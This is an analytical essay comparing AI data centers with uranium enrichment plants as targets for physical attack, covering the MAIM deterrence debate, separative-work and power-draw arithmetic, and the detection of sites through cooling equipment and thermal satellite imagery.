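# Data centers and uranium enrichment plants compared as targets for physical attack

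## What the two kinds of facility do and why they are compared

An enrichment plant raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, for reactor fuel or for weapons. An AI data center is one building, or several neighboring ones, full of chips specialized for AI. The two have little in common technically, but strategists compare them because either can be the bottleneck in a project that a rival state fears, and that state may prefer to destroy the facility before the product leaves it. In June 2025 Israel and the United States struck Iran's three enrichment sites, and Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programs, presumes that the attacks destroyed many of the machines inside. Some writers on AI policy think that the data centers behind the most advanced ("frontier") AI models are just as vulnerable to attack. Others doubt that an attacker could hit enough of them, or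 that doing so would achieve much.

### What a centrifuge plant does

Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to *Fuel Enrichment Plant (FEP)*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative profile of Iran's Natanz plant. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Most power reactors need a few percent uranium-235, and weapon designs typically call for about 90 percent. Chemical methods barely separate the two isotopes, so a plant has to sort them by weight. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall while more of the lighter ones stay near the middle. Each centrifuge produces two streams, one a little richer in uranium-235 and one a little poorer.

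A single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly and handles very little of it, so operators pipe many together into a cascade. Each stage further enriches the output of the one before and sends its poorer stream back for another pass. Iran's cascades each held 174 machines before the strikes. A plant runs multiple cascades in parallel, producing a small amount of enriched uranium and a large amount of depleted uranium, called "tails".

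Kilograms are a bad measure of all this effort, because a kilogram at 90 percent has cost far more sorting than a kilogram at 5. The industry counts in separative work units (SWU) instead. The definition assigns a value per kilogram to uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work, in SWU, is the product's mass in kilograms times its value, plus the same quantity for the tails, minus the same quantity for the feed. A plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can perform in a year.

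Iran Watch calculates that making the fuel for five weapons takes about 19,460 SWU starting from natural uranium, about 5,990 from Iran's 5 percent stock, and about 560 from its 60 percent stock. Roughly 97 percent of the work is therefore done by the time uranium reaches 60 percent. This matters for bombing because the enriched stock can be stored away from the plant, so destroying the plant may not destroy the stock.

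Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can check these quantities where a state lets them in. They record how much gas enters and leaves the cascades, how enriched it is, and how many centrifuges are running. An analysis in Nuclear Engineering International used those records, which were a better guide than the claims of Iranian officials, to work out how well Iran's centrifuges at Natanz performed.

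### What a training cluster does

A training cluster is a set of linked chips, on one site or several, that work together to train a single AI model. It takes in electricity and data, such as text, code and images. The model starts as a very long list of more or less random numbers, called weights. The chips run a batch of data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. Then they combine their results and start on the next batch. A large training run repeats this for weeks or months. Apart from heat, the output is the final weights, which people can copy like any other file.

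Analysts measure the size of such a data center by its IT power or in H100-equivalents. IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and other overheads. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, so a chip that does the relevant arithmetic three times as fast counts as three. This unit lets analysts add up the capacity of sites with different hardware, much as SWU per year does for plants with different centrifuges.

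The two units are only partly alike. An analyst who knows a plant's feed, tails and SWU per year can use the formula above to calculate the maximum amount of weapon-grade uranium it can make, but there is no such formula for predicting a finished model's capabilities from the number of chips. The same chips can also be used to answer customers' questions with a model trained elsewhere, whereas a cascade has few uses other than enrichment.

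### The claim that data centers are exposed

The comparison became common mostly through *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to react violently to any rival that nears a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each side holds back because the other would sabotage its project first, rather than because the other could retaliate, as in the Cold War.

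The scheme depends on sabotage being feasible, and Hendrycks and colleagues are confident that it is, citing the "relative ease of sabotaging" a threatening AI project. They say that large data centers are "easily observed by satellite" and that those above ground have no adequate defense against hypersonic missiles. An owner could bury the chips, but this would be very expensive and take a long time. Their precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant. Their ladder of possible attacks begins with covert sabotage, and they judge kinetic attacks (physical strikes, as opposed to cyberattacks) "likely unnecessary".

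Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated the claim in September, three months after the strikes on Iran. They wrote that frontier data centers are "so large and heat-emitting that they cannot easily be placed underground". They also explicitly likened MAIM to the continuing American preemption of Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is fair evidence that states will attack facilities they fear. It is much weaker evidence that the two kinds of facility are physically alike, and Fordow, the most famous of the Iranian plants, fits it poorly because it was both secret and deep underground.

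Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such attacks before *Superintelligence Strategy* did. In TIME magazine in 2023, he argued for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies and open research questions, also treats AI projects as exposed. It rates both their visibility and the potential for sabotage as likely high at present, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but adds that this could change.

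Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which was built in secret and became public in 2009, was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. The floor area below is an estimate for the centrifuges alone, assuming one square meter each, as at Natanz.

| | Enrichment plant of Fordow's size | Large site for frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | About 3,000 centrifuges (Iran Watch) | Many thousands of advanced chips (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) |
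| Space | About 32,000 square feet, or two professional hockey rinks (Iran Watch) | Too large to place underground easily (Hendrycks and Khoja) |
| Cost of hardware | | Billions of dollars (Hendrycks and Khoja) |

Floor area is a poor measure of a plant's capacity. Iran's oldest centrifuge model, the IR-1, managed about 0.8 SWU a year at Natanz, so 3,000 of them would deliver around 2,400 and take eight years to make five weapons' worth of fuel from natural uranium. Barzashka, in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, used IR-1 performance and judged the plant poorly sized for either a commercial or a military program, which led her to suspect that Iran planned several such plants. A plant of nearly the same size, with a floor area of two hockey rinks and the mix of newer machines that Iran had installed by 2025, could reach about 14,300 SWU a year on Iran Watch's figures, nearly six times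 as much. Chips improve too, so a count of data center buildings, or even of chips, also becomes outdated as a measure of capacity.

### Who disputes it

RAND, a research organization with long ties to the US military, published the first substantial reply eight days after the paper appeared. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that the threat is not credible and that a standoff built on it would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr has since expanded on the physical part of the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This argument depends on the number of targets, so it leaves open whether any single site is hard to destroy, and it weakens if a handful of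 sites hold most of what matters.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, dispute how exposed data centers are, arguing that developers might conceal them, bury them or distribute the work, and could rebuild what they lost or move the training elsewhere. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would delay a determined rival without stopping it. Its main evidence is Stuxnet, the worm that proponents also cite, which probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that chips and data centers reveal how close a rival is to superintelligence. *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* criticizes the game theory, arguing that the scheme never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither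 side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Much of this debate is about politics and resolve, and would continue even if every data center were exposed and easy to identify. Oscar Delaney's later review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then attack with enough effect to delay American AI by six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these come to about 25 percent. Physical vulnerability affects only the second and third estimates, along with fear of a world war. But a threat to destroy something is credible only if the attacker can destroy it, so the physical question comes first.

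### Four questions inside "easy target"

A site can be an easy target in one respect and a hard one in another. The dispute about data centers mixes four questions, which have different answers for a centrifuge hall.

1. Can an attacker find the site? Iran began Fordow in secret, and smaller plants are possible: about 1,000 centrifuges would fit in the space of two and a half basketball courts. Hendrycks and colleagues think that satellites settle the matter for data centers. Wildeford and Delaney accept that today's projects rely on large data centers but allow for concealed ones later.

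2. Can outsiders tell what goes on inside? A wrong answer could start a war for nothing. Arnold imagines American analysts who watch China stockpile advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Even a correct report that a training run is under way leaves the danger uncertain, since developers themselves cannot say in advance how good their next model will be at, for instance, finding flaws in software, as MIRI points out.

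3. Can the owner protect the site, or spread the work over many? Enrichment divides neatly. On Iran Watch's estimates, two plants of 1,044 centrifuges finish in 23 days what one such plant finishes in 45. Chips that train one model have to keep exchanging results, so distance between them has a price. Policy matters here as well as engineering. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise look to resilience to deter conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to refrain from hardening that a rival could read as a drastic escalation. On their view exposure is partly a condition that governments should agree to preserve, which is an odd thing to have to ask for if it were permanent.

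4. Does destroying the site remove the capability? Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium at 60 percent before the June strikes, and Israel's prime minister has said that the attacks did not destroy its stockpile. Model weights are easier still to keep in a second place. Owners can also rebuild, which makes the length of the delay the thing to measure, and the two sides of the debate have different lengths in mind. Delaney counts six months as success. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off superintelligence for "some years", until states have a more verifiable arrangement, so a strike that cost a rival one year would pass his test and might well fail theirs.

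## Power draw as a sign of location

A very large electrical load needs supply equipment that outsiders can see, so they can use that equipment to look for undisclosed sites. This works far better for AI training sites than for centrifuge plants. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one weapon a year can run on roughly the power of thirty American homes, while the largest AI data center needs as much power as a million homes.

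### The arithmetic for one weapon a year

Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, gives a rule of thumb of about 5,000 SWU for one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium. The formula in the previous section gives nearly the same answer. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the quantity that matters for a weapon, and at 90 percent enrichment that means 27.8 kilograms of uranium. Suppose the plant starts from natural uranium (0.711 percent uranium-235) and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. Each kilogram of product then takes 218.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so:

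SWU per kilogram = 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193

For 27.8 kilograms this comes to about 5,360 SWU, which is also Boyer's exact figure. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, gets 4,750 SWU, mainly because he takes the 25 kilograms as the weight of all the uranium, not just the uranium-235. Iran Watch's estimate for five weapons is about 3,900 SWU each, so Iran Watch must assume less uranium per weapon, richer tails or both. All of these estimates are within 25% of 5,000 SWU.

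Gaseous diffusion, the older method, pumps uranium gas through membranes and uses about 2,400 kWh per SWU, according to Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*. Boyer puts the electricity use of centrifuges at one-fiftieth of that, or about 50 kWh per SWU. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, the average power is:

Centrifuges: 5,000 × 50 / 8,760 ≈ 29 kW

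Gaseous diffusion: 5,000 × 2,400 / 8,760 ≈ 1,370 kW, or 1.4 MW

The centrifuge figure is on the low side. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) gives a range of 100 to 300 kWh per SWU, which would mean 57 to 171 kW. Habib's plant needs 200 kW because he assumes 1,000 machines of Pakistan's P-2 design at 200 watts each. Real plants also have overheads, and an owner may want more than one bomb a year. On Habib's figures, a plant that fuels a single large power reactor must supply about 110,000 SWU a year. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, such a plant could instead make material for about twenty bombs. Even that plant would draw an average of only 0.6 MW at 50 kWh per SWU, or just under 4 MW at 300.

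Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and permits. In late November 2026 it listed Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, as the largest, with 1,037 MW of IT power. The site had overtaken SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which led in September with 946 MW. New Carlisle's IT power is about 36,000 times the 29 kW of the one-weapon centrifuge plant and about 760 times the 1.4 MW of its diffusion equivalent. With Habib's figure of 200 kW for the centrifuge plant, the first ratio falls to about 5,200.

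These ratios compare an average power draw with a capacity. Epoch AI says data centers typically use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, but cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to IT power, so the two corrections roughly cancel.

### Why gaseous diffusion is the closer match

Comparing the world's largest data center with the smallest useful enrichment plant somewhat exaggerates the difference in power draw. Large gaseous diffusion plants used as much electricity as today's AI sites. The American diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, needed about 2,260 MW at its full capacity of 8.3 million SWU a year and typically drew about 1,000 MW, according to Zhang and von Hippel. They estimate 86 MW for the much smaller plant at Lanzhou, China's first source of weapon-grade uranium.

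| Facility | Capacity (SWU a year) | Electrical power | New Carlisle's IT power as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant, one weapon a year, 50 kWh per SWU | 5,000 | 29 kW | 36,000 |
| Centrifuge plant, one weapon a year, P-2 machines | 5,000 | 200 kW | 5,200 |
| Centrifuge plant for one large reactor, 50 kWh per SWU | 110,000 | 0.6 MW | 1,700 |
| Diffusion plant, one weapon a year | 5,000 | 1.4 MW | 760 |
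| Lanzhou diffusion plant | 300,000 | 86 MW | 12 |
| Portsmouth diffusion plant, typical operation | 8.3 million at full capacity | 1,000 MW | 1 |

The first large diffusion plant was K-25 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, built for the Manhattan Project. According to the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (2005), the government chose Tennessee partly because the Tennessee Valley Authority's coal and hydroelectric plants could supply the power needed. K-25 also had its own powerhouse, with 14 turbine generators rated at 238 MW in total. That was nearly twice the capacity of the nearby Norris Dam, according to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*.

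In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, published in International Security, Kemp (2014) argues that centrifuges have removed this kind of visibility. He says nearly any state can build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials, and that a secret program is extremely hard to detect. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret British and American government studies. He concludes that controls on technology will no longer be enough and that policy may have to return to addressing why states want nuclear weapons.

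In *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, the blogger Milan (2025) quotes the article's comparison of the two methods. By 1945 the Oak Ridge diffusion plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant making enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million.

Kemp's contrast changes both the enrichment method and the size of the plant. A diffusion plant that made one bomb's worth a year would draw only 1.4 MW on average, which diesel generators could also supply. But diffusion does not scale down well. One stage raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.4 percent, according to Physics Today (2008), so a plant needs thousands of stages to reach weapon grade. Even first-generation centrifuges need only 30 to 40 stages. The smallest diffusion plant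 that Zhang and von Hippel list, at Capenhurst in Britain, had a capacity of at least 100,000 SWU a year, so it would have drawn at least 27 MW at full output.

Oak Ridge's heavy electrical load was partly a result of when the plant was built. In 1940 scientists thought diffusion and the centrifuge were the two most likely methods for large-scale separation, and diffusion promised less mechanical trouble, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. Engineers did not yet have reliable bearings for machines that spun as fast as centrifuges. Once they did, centrifuges could make the same product with a small fraction of the electricity. A data center's power draw is more like K-25's than Natanz's, but this similarity depends on current technology.

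### What a large load leaves behind

A site that takes hundreds of megawatts from the grid needs high-voltage lines and a large substation to step the voltage down. The utility has to plan for that load years ahead. In the United States, this planning produces public records, such as filings with regulators and grid operators, and construction needs permits. Epoch AI uses permits, satellite images and company disclosures to date each step in a site's growth. By November 2026 it covered 96 data centers with a combined 19.6 GW of facility power, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

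The list is impressive for an outside group without spies or military satellites, but it is incomplete. In September, when it had 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page estimated that it covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Some of the rest is in smaller sites or in places the researchers have not yet reached, so it is not necessarily hidden. Most of the large sites on the list are in the United States, where owners have little reason to conceal them and officials publish the paperwork. A government running a secret project would withhold its permits, and a rival would have to rely on imagery and intelligence. Still, outsiders can evidently study a Chinese site well below the record size, at least once they know where it is. The same page reports on Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia and estimates its computing capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's.

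On-site generation removes some signs of a data center's location and adds others. A data center that makes all its own electricity needs no transmission line and files no request with a grid operator. But New Carlisle's capacity corresponds to between 1.2 and 1.6 GW with overheads included, and generating that much takes a large power station with a gas pipeline or heavy fuel deliveries, exhaust stacks and, in the United States, air-pollution permits. The old diffusion plants had similarly visible power stations. K-25 had its powerhouse, and a satellite image of Lanzhou that Zhang and von Hippel reproduce shows a coal-fired plant with a coal pile and conveyor belts. On-site generation makes a small centrifuge plant harder to find, because its diesel generator could pass for a hospital's backup supply and the utility would not need to know about the plant.

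### Iraq's electromagnetic program

Heavy power use does not always lead to discovery. Foreign governments did not identify Iraq's main enrichment plant in the 1980s, even though Iraq had chosen electromagnetic separation, which needs a lot of electricity. In this method, magnets bend a beam of uranium ions, and the heavier ions follow a wider curve. The United States had used it during World War II at Y-12, another of the Oak Ridge plants. A chart in Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* compares Y-12's use with 1 percent of the country's electricity generation, equivalent to a steady 311 MW. Iraq designed its plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, for a load on the order of 100 MW, thousands of times what a one-weapon centrifuge plant needs.

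Western intelligence largely missed the program before the 1991 Gulf War. The buildings at Tarmiya were large and plainly visible from above, but they had no security fence and no obvious power supply. The site lay inside a larger military zone, so it did not need its own fence, and its electricity arrived underground from a substation some distance away. *Uranium Signatures*, a technical review of detection methods, lists unexplained special security around an industrial site as a possible sign of a secret nuclear facility, but Tarmiya did not show this sign either.

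Analysts were also watching for centrifuges, which Iraq was developing as well, in a covert program that began in the summer of 1987, according to Physics Today. Few people thought a modern program would revive electromagnetic separation, because the United States had abandoned it for producing uranium soon after World War II as too wasteful. Iraq's electromagnetic program came to light in the months after the 1991 Gulf War, when a defector described it and inspectors photographed trucks carrying away the equipment.

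Iraq's experience therefore shows that high power draw does not always lead to discovery. It is weaker evidence about a data center the size of New Carlisle, because Tarmiya's planned load was about a tenth as large and its actual consumption was well below that, with only a few of its separators running when the war began. Analysts today are also unlikely to dismiss AI data centers as an obsolete technology. The lesson that applies best to data centers is that people can look at a large industrial site and fail to recognize what it is.

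### Other users of the same power

Analysts cannot identify a site's user from its power draw alone, even when they know the figure accurately. An aluminum smelter needs about 14,000 kWh of electricity per tonne of metal, so one that makes half a million tonnes a year averages 800 MW. A group of advanced chip factories can draw hundreds of megawatts. Both need large substations and heavy transmission lines, so this equipment is not unique to AI sites. The pattern of consumption over time might help distinguish them, but foreign analysts usually do not have the utility's records. Analysts therefore also look at the buildings, especially the cooling units, from which they can estimate power.

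Power draw is also an unreliable measure of computing capacity. New Carlisle has more IT power than Colossus 2, but Epoch AI puts its capacity at 818,000 H100-equivalents, against 1,112,000 for Colossus 2. The sites use different chips, and New Carlisle needs about 50% more power per H100-equivalent. An outsider who knew only their electrical loads would rank their computing capacity in the wrong order.

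A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square meter, much like a food-service business, and can occupy a building that looks like any other factory, according to Physics Today. Diffusion plants needed around 10,000 watts per square meter.

Habib also tested whether centrifuges might leave a distinctive trace on the power line. Their motors run at high frequencies, so a plant must convert the ordinary supply, and some electrical noise could leak back into the grid. He ran a small motor at 400 Hz through such a converter and measured the line about two feet away. Noise rose across a wide range of frequencies, but he saw no distinct signal at 400 Hz. One small motor is a limited test, but it offers no evidence that centrifuges can be detected from the grid. He also calculated that the magnetic field of 1,000 unshielded centrifuges could be detected from only one or two kilometers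 away.

### Growth and efficiency

The largest AI sites are becoming harder to overlook as their power draw grows. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. An earlier study of leading AI supercomputers found that their power needs had doubled every year. Epoch AI calculated that, at that pace, the largest would need 9 GW by 2030. Few industrial sites use that much power.

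Rising efficiency makes a data center of a given capacity harder to find by its power draw. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the record for power. The two rates imply that a given amount of computing needs about 30 percent less power each year. If that continued, it would take about eleven years to reach a fiftyfold saving, the size Boyer gives for the move from diffusion to centrifuges. That forecast is uncertain because both trends are fitted to only a few record-holding sites. The decline still matters because a rival may fear a particular level of capability more than it fears the largest project. Matching today's largest site will take less electricity each year, although frontier projects will remain conspicuous as long as they take all the power they can get.

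## Waste heat and cooling equipment seen from above

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. The chips do no mechanical work and store no energy, so a site that draws 100 MW must shed about 100 million joules a second, as the blogger Andy Masley points out. Cooling therefore has to grow with computing, and most of the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors. *Turning down the heat from data centers* (ASU News, 2026) reports an Arizona State University field study in which air left rows of air-cooled condensers 14 to 25 °F (8 to 14 °C) warmer than its surroundings. A cubic meter of air carries off about 1,200 joules for each degree Celsius it warms. With that much warming, a 100 MW site has to move 6,000 to 11,000 cubic meters of air a second, enough to fill two to four Olympic swimming pools.

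Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) says that a key reason outsiders can find large data centers is that chillers on that scale are hard to hide. Epoch AI also uses the cooling equipment to estimate a site's power.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI works in four steps.

1. Analysts obtain satellite or aerial images, ideally with pixels of 30 cm or less, and identify the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, look like boxes with many small fans on top. Cooling towers, which cool water by letting some of it evaporate, have fewer and much larger fans.
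2. They count the units and the fans on each, and measure the fans' diameter or the unit's floor area.
3. They enter these measurements into a regression, a formula fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It gives the heat that one unit can remove. Chillers and towers have separate formulas.
4. They convert cooling capacity into electrical power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

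Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is included because power supplies and lights also give off heat, so a site needs somewhat more cooling than its computers alone require. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of all the energy a data center uses to the energy its computing equipment uses. Operators usually report it as an average over time, and Google's was 1.09 in 2025. Epoch AI needs the ratio at full capacity, which is higher because cooling equipment uses the most power on hot days. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners.

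Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The regression gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document puts the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, and one ton to 4,396 watts of heat:

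144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent. However, the convention assumes that the water cools by 10 °F in the tower, so the permit confirms the water flow directly but the heat only indirectly. If the water cooled by 12 °F, the same flow would carry away 254 MW.

The 210.5 MW figure corresponds to between 175 and 210 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2, depending on how much of the other equipment's heat the towers remove.

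### How far off the estimates are

Epoch AI calculates that 80 percent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it estimates at 500 MW would have an 80 percent chance of being between about 360 and 700 MW. In the two cases where its researchers learned the real cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where they had another reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's estimates were 77 to 118 percent of that value. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had adjusted it using the same reference data. Manufacturers' specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two, because the heat a machine can remove depends on its operating conditions.

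Power estimates based on cooling equipment alone can span a wide range. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), cites Epoch AI estimates of roughly 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, the older of SpaceXAI's sites in Memphis. The published figure is 300 MW. Other evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on power, which gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

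Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. When Epoch AI's researchers first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. That made the mistake easy to catch, but they might have missed a smaller one.

Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside to count, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design. Its researchers expect the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building, but for now it is a sizable exception because Amazon is among the largest data center builders.

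An error of 40 percent is serious for a government estimating how much computing a rival has, but much less so for one that only wants to know whether a building is a large data center. To identify one, Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation together. A warehouse may have a similar roof, but it will have trucks and loading bays around its edges, as FAS notes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also suggests that cooling may distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings, but that satellite images probably cannot distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

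It is also easier to recognize a data center than to find one by searching a whole country. Epoch AI's researchers found an Amazon site in Mississippi by scanning satellite images, but they already knew the county from news reports and had an Amazon site in Indiana for comparison. The FAS author, a professional imagery analyst, doubts that anyone can reliably pick out even very large data centers without some idea of where to look. The same analyst says that identifying the main features requires a resolution of 50 cm, and the small fans on chillers require better than 30 cm. Images that sharp are expensive to buy over wide areas.

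Ordinary photographs show construction better than operation. In April 2025, a press release announced that the steel structures of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but FAS found that parts of the foundations were still missing in an image from earlier that month. A finished building changes much less. An analyst can count its fans but cannot tell how fast they are turning, so the count indicates the site's capacity but not how much of it is in use. Infrared images might show how much is in use.

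### Enrichment plants in infrared

Warmer surfaces emit more infrared radiation, so a satellite can measure roof temperatures by day or night in clear skies. Bernstein tested this on the Portsmouth diffusion plant with images from the Landsat-5 satellite, whose thermal pixels were 120 meters on a side. He went through about 200 archived images from 1988 to 1998, discarded those that were cloudy, corrupted or impossible to preview, and chose two of the remaining 50, from February 1991 and March 1994. Each of the plant's three process buildings covered only eight or nine pixels.

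The buildings stood out in both images, with roofs 11 to 12 °C warmer than the scene average in 1991, when the wind was stronger, and 18 to 22 °C warmer in 1994. Sunlight caused some of this difference, and Bernstein had no image of the plant switched off for comparison, so he calculated how much the machinery alone would warm the roof. Assuming 60 °C under the ceiling, the roof would be 14 °C warmer than the outside air on a 4 °C day and 6 °C warmer on a 35 °C day. Landsat-5 could detect differences of a few degrees.

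He had less success detecting a partial shutdown. By 1994 the operators had stopped 85 to 90 percent of the stages in one building. Its roof was 4 °C cooler than the roof of the building with the largest stages, compared with 0.6 °C cooler in 1991. But blurring from image processing could account for about 2 °C of the difference, and uneven wind could also have affected it, so he drew no firm conclusion.

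The satellite detected heat passing through the plant's roofs, which was a small part of the total. Bernstein's figures imply a flow of about 200 watts per square meter, or less than 80 MW for all three buildings, whereas the plant typically drew 1,000 MW. Cooling towers and roof vents removed most of the rest.

Only five plants in the world, all using gaseous diffusion, seemed suitable for the method: two in the United States, one in France and possibly two in China. Bernstein estimated that a plant had to cover roughly ten pixels, and the one at Lanzhou, which covered about six, was barely visible in Landsat-5 images. Because owners could also disguise changes in roof temperature, he recommended using thermal images to prompt inspections rather than replace them.

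### What newer satellites resolve

Public thermal sensors have improved only modestly since then. Landsat-8 has 100-meter pixels, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). NASA's *ECOSTRESS Swath Land Surface Temperature and Emissivity Instantaneous L2 Global* data, collected from the International Space Station, have 70-meter pixels.

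The British company SatVu has improved resolution much more, to 3.5 meters. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, and HotSat-2 followed in March 2026. SatVu released images from HotSat-2 in May. The company says they show, among other things, an Indian refinery running below capacity (Developments Today, *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure*).

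The table shows how many pixels would cover one of Portsmouth's larger process buildings, and how many would cover a hypothetical above-ground hall with Fordow's floor area.

| Sensor | Pixel size | Portsmouth building (13 hectares) | Hall of Fordow's size (0.3 hectares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat-5 | 120 m | 9 | 0.2 |
| Landsat-8 | 100 m | 13 | 0.3 |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 27 | 0.6 |
| Landsat-7 | 60 m | 36 | 0.8 |
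| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | 10,600 | 240 |

SatVu's images are sharper than Landsat's, but each scene covers only about 16 square kilometers, while a Landsat scene covers more than 31,000. Covering China once would take about 600,000 SatVu scenes. SatVu's satellite is therefore much better suited to checking a known site than to finding an unknown one.

### Data centers in infrared

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for detecting concealed data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates it as highly feasible within a year and proposes looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day. Data centers may do this because their chips run constantly, while other buildings warm and cool. The idea is sensible, but there is little published evidence for it. FAS still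 listed a thermal study of data centers as future work after HotSat-2's launch.

A university poster from HAQAST (2025), a NASA program that helps people use satellite data, presents Landsat-8 thermal images from the first half of 2022 in which one Atlanta data center is visibly warmer than its surroundings. The poster includes no comparison with an idle data center or a warehouse, so sunlight on the large roof could explain part or all of the difference.

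The most detailed public thermal image is of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, which uses similar amounts of power to data centers but for a different kind of computing. SatVu (2025) says its 3.5-meter image shows rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards separately and lets viewers tell which parts of the site are active. If so, the image shows activity that ordinary photographs do not. But SatVu sells the images, and it did not publish electricity records that others could use to check its reading. The site is also an easy case because it consumes 700 MW, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The image was probably about two years old when SatVu released it.

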